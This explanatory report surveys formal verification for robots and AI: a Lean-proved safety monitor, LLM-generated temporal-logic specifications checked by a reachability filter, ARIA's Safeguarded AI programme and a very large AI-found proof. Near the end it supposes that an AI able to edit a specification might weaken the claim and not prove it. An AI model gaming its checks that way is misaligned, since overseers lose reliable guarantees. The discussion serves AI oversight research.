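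In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap when they examined an existing system that uses a camera to choose where an arm should grip a drifting object. They wrote 20 requirements for it, such as avoiding collisions, touching the correct spot and applying suitable force. They used mathematical proofs to check some of the software, and runtime monitors to check it in operation. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. But on a physical test rig, requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware. Such problems are much easier to fix before launch, because a spacecraft cannot easily return for repairs.

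### A safety monitor proved correct in Lean

Webster and colleagues had to write their requirements as formulas for the model checker, as code for the simulator and as English for the trials. Each translation could change the meaning. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) removes one of these translations for a monitor that supervises a robot working near a person. The monitor is written in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs, and a computer checks every step of each proof.

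The monitor receives the distance between the person and the robot, the robot's speed, the force between them, whether a person is present and whether there is an emergency signal. It compares the measurements with limits that the user has set and chooses an action:

| Risk | Cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody is present, or the person is far enough away | Continue |
| Warning | The person is within the warning distance, or the robot is too fast | Slow down |
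| Danger | The person is within the stopping distance, or the force is too high | Protective stop |
| Emergency | There is an emergency signal | Emergency stop |

If several causes apply, the most serious one counts. A separate policy lists the actions permitted at each level of risk. At the danger level, for example, it permits a protective stop or an emergency stop. Rashid proved three main properties for all possible limits and measurements:

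- The monitor always chooses a permitted action.
- It lets the robot continue normally only if it has classified the risk as safe.
- It never chooses a harsher action when the policy permits a milder one.

The proofs are simple. There are only ten permitted combinations of risk and action, so a person could check the first and third properties by hand in a few minutes. The advantage is that the definitions in the proof are also the program that runs, so an engineer doesn't have to rewrite a verified model in another programming language, where a typing mistake could make the program differ from the model.

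The theorems hold for any limits, including absurd ones. If a user set the stopping distance to one centimetre, the monitor would let the robot come dangerously close and still satisfy every theorem. Rashid leaves the user to choose and justify the limits. A single stopping distance also ignores speed, although the warehouse robot needs about twice as much space at 2 metres per second as at 1. If the sensors miss a person, the monitor will treat the area as empty and let the robot continue.

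Apart from the proofs, the only evidence so far is that the monitor chose the expected action in seven example situations, such as a person standing too close or a robot moving too fast. The monitor has not yet run on a physical robot or received live sensor data.

### Checking a language model's translation

A monitor's user must at least choose some numbers. An operator who sends a drone on a mission needs a whole specification, and few operators can write temporal logic. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, gave the translation to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The operator types a command in English, and the model turns it into a formula with time limits. A shortened example is:

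F₍₀,₃₀₎ goal ∧ G₍₀,₃₀₎ ¬obstacle

It requires the vehicle to reach the goal within the next 30 seconds and to stay out of the obstacle throughout. Here ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

A conventional program, rather than the language model, plans the route once a filter has checked that the mission is possible. The filter works backwards from the goal and calculates every starting state from which the vehicle could arrive in time without entering a forbidden area. If the vehicle's current state is not among them, the filter rejects the mission. It checks each part of the formula separately, so it can identify the part that causes the problem. The language model then explains the problem to the operator in English.

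In the first test, a virtual school bus had to reach three places between 8:30 and 9:00 a.m. The only route to the third went through a school zone that was closed until 9:00. Choi and colleagues asked three language models whether the mission was possible. ChatGPT-4o answered that it was, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 answered that it was difficult but potentially possible. The filter correctly rejected the mission every time. All three models were about a year old or older when the study came out, so newer ones might do better.

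ChatGPT-4o's translation also made the obstacles smaller than the prompt had specified, apparently because the model numbered the squares of the map instead of using their edges. The school zone, one unit deep and three wide, became a line two units long. Under that formula, the bus could drive around the end of the line and reach the third place. The filter probably gave the right answer because it had the correct map. It can alert an operator to an impossible mission, but it has no general way to detect that a possible mission differs from the one the operator wanted.

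In the second test, a small real drone had to visit two places and avoid three obstacles within 30 seconds. The route planner needed 286 seconds for the original formula and 41 seconds after the researchers split it into simpler parts. Planning still took longer than the flight. The researchers also changed one part to require the drone to be in two distant places at once. The filter found that part, and the language model suggested visiting the places separately.

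One drawback of splitting the formula is that it can rule out jobs the robot could do. Suppose the operator wants a robot to stay out of a storeroom until it has collected a key, and then to fetch a box from the storeroom. The simpler version forbids the storeroom for the whole mission, so the filter would reject the job.

The filter can also accept an impossible job. If one goal is 20 metres east and another is 20 metres west, a robot moving at 1 metre per second can reach either within 30 seconds, but not both. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to remove it. Accepting an impossible job is less serious than a mistranslation, because the route planner should fail to find a route.

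### ARIA's change of direction

These studies prove fairly small properties. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, wanted to provide the kind of guarantees for advanced AI that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. It originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme's budget is £59 million, according to its page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA also funds 15 smaller projects outside the programme, listed in its *Mathematics for Safe AI*, with up to £500,000 each.

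The approach needs a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, a specification and a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check. A specification could limit the extra risk that an AI's action creates:

P(harm if the AI acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + ε

Here P stands for probability, and ε is the small increase that people are prepared to accept.

A certificate can be much shorter than a search through every possible behaviour. Suppose a robot is *x* metres from its charging station and halves that distance every second. An engineer can choose the function V(x) = x² and check that it always decreases:

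V(x/2) = x²/4 < x² for every x except 0

This one inequality shows that the robot approaches the station from any starting point. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. If a neural network controls the robot, people may be unable to write V by hand. Researchers can instead train a second network to serve as V, then verify that it decreases everywhere it should. Finding the function takes a lot of computing, much more than checking it.

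In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this work. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved that part's £18 million budget to tools for writing, storing and checking proofs.

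Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, set out the new plan in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* makes cybersecurity the first application. An earlier DARPA programme provides a good precedent. In it, formally verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attempts by testers to break into real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. The proofs for such software used to require much more work as the software grew, and ARIA hopes that AI will remove this obstacle.

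The new direction is less useful for robotics. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that combine software with physical processes. Ammann still lists robots that work near people as a possible later use, but the programme ends in late 2027.

### What a very large proof can and cannot establish

AI can now write very large proofs that a computer checks. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).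 *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also confirmed the result with computer checks.

Reading 17 million lines at one per second would take 197 days without a break. Mathematicians can rely on the result without reading them all, but they need to trust the program that checks the proof and confirm that the Lean version of the hypothesis and its definitions match the usual ones. The hypothesis fits in a sentence, and mathematicians agree on what it means.

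An AI might quickly prove that a warehouse robot always stops in time, but the proof would assume certain things about the brakes, the distance sensor and people's walking speed. No proof can establish that these assumptions hold in a particular building, so someone has to check them by measurement, and repeat the measurements when the floor, the tyres or the staff change. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

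When proofs take little effort to produce, it is also more tempting to let an AI write the assumptions. If two assumptions contradict each other, every claim follows from them. Suppose a model requires braking of at least 2 m/s² in one place and limits it to 1 m/s² in another. No robot could satisfy both, so Lean would accept a proof that the robot never hits anyone, and also a proof that it always does. ARIA argued in 2025 that it would be much harder for an AI to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true if people settle the specification first, but if the AI can also change the specification, weakening the claim may be easier than proving the original one.

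AI can also help people check specifications. Ammann wants tools that look for unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team could supervise many AI agents. For the handover robot, such a tool might flag the case where the worker looks away, or the lack of any trial with an unready worker, but the engineers would still have to run that trial.

### Is the roadmap's timetable too slow?

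Farrell and colleagues divided the work ahead into three periods:

| 0 to 10 years | 10 to 20 years | More than 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Shared case studies for comparing methods | Languages for writing contracts between components | Systems that monitor and verify themselves |
| Standard terminology | Automatic creation of monitors from specifications | Broad acceptance by regulators |
| Standard scoring systems | Reusable patterns for assurance cases | Certified systems that combine neural networks with logical reasoning |
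| Templates for evidence | Verification tools that work together | |

The middle period runs from 2036 to 2046, counted from the report's publication. The participants drew up the roadmap in 2024, before AI could write proofs as long as it can now. The published version mentions the energy use of large language models as a concern, but does not discuss what the models might do for verification.

The timetable for the middle column looks much too slow. Connecting verification tools is well suited to AI because it is mostly programming and a computer can check much of the result. Some of the work is not new. Webster and colleagues cited a 2002 method for turning temporal-logic formulas into monitors, although the monitors in the roadmap must also be able to follow a system as it changes. ARIA is already funding a common way to describe different kinds of systems, which it wants to deliver before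 2028.

The case for slower progress is strongest in the other two columns. An AI could draft standard terminology in an afternoon, but two research communities would still have to adopt it. Regulators need time to learn how much to rely on a new kind of evidence. Physical trials, such as those in which volunteers pull on table legs, would take just as long even with a proof ready. Proofs about perception face an earlier obstacle, since nobody can yet state exactly what a pedestrian looks like. ARIA's own choice also supports the case for slower progress, since it turned to information technology partly because researchers in that field get feedback much faster.

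Regulators can sometimes accept an autonomous system without proofs. The public evidence for the safety of driverless taxis consists mainly of crash statistics, which taxi companies can collect over millions of miles because most mistakes are minor. The operator of a robot inside a nuclear plant cannot gather evidence that way, so it has more to gain from cheaper proofs, if someone can measure the conditions they depend on.
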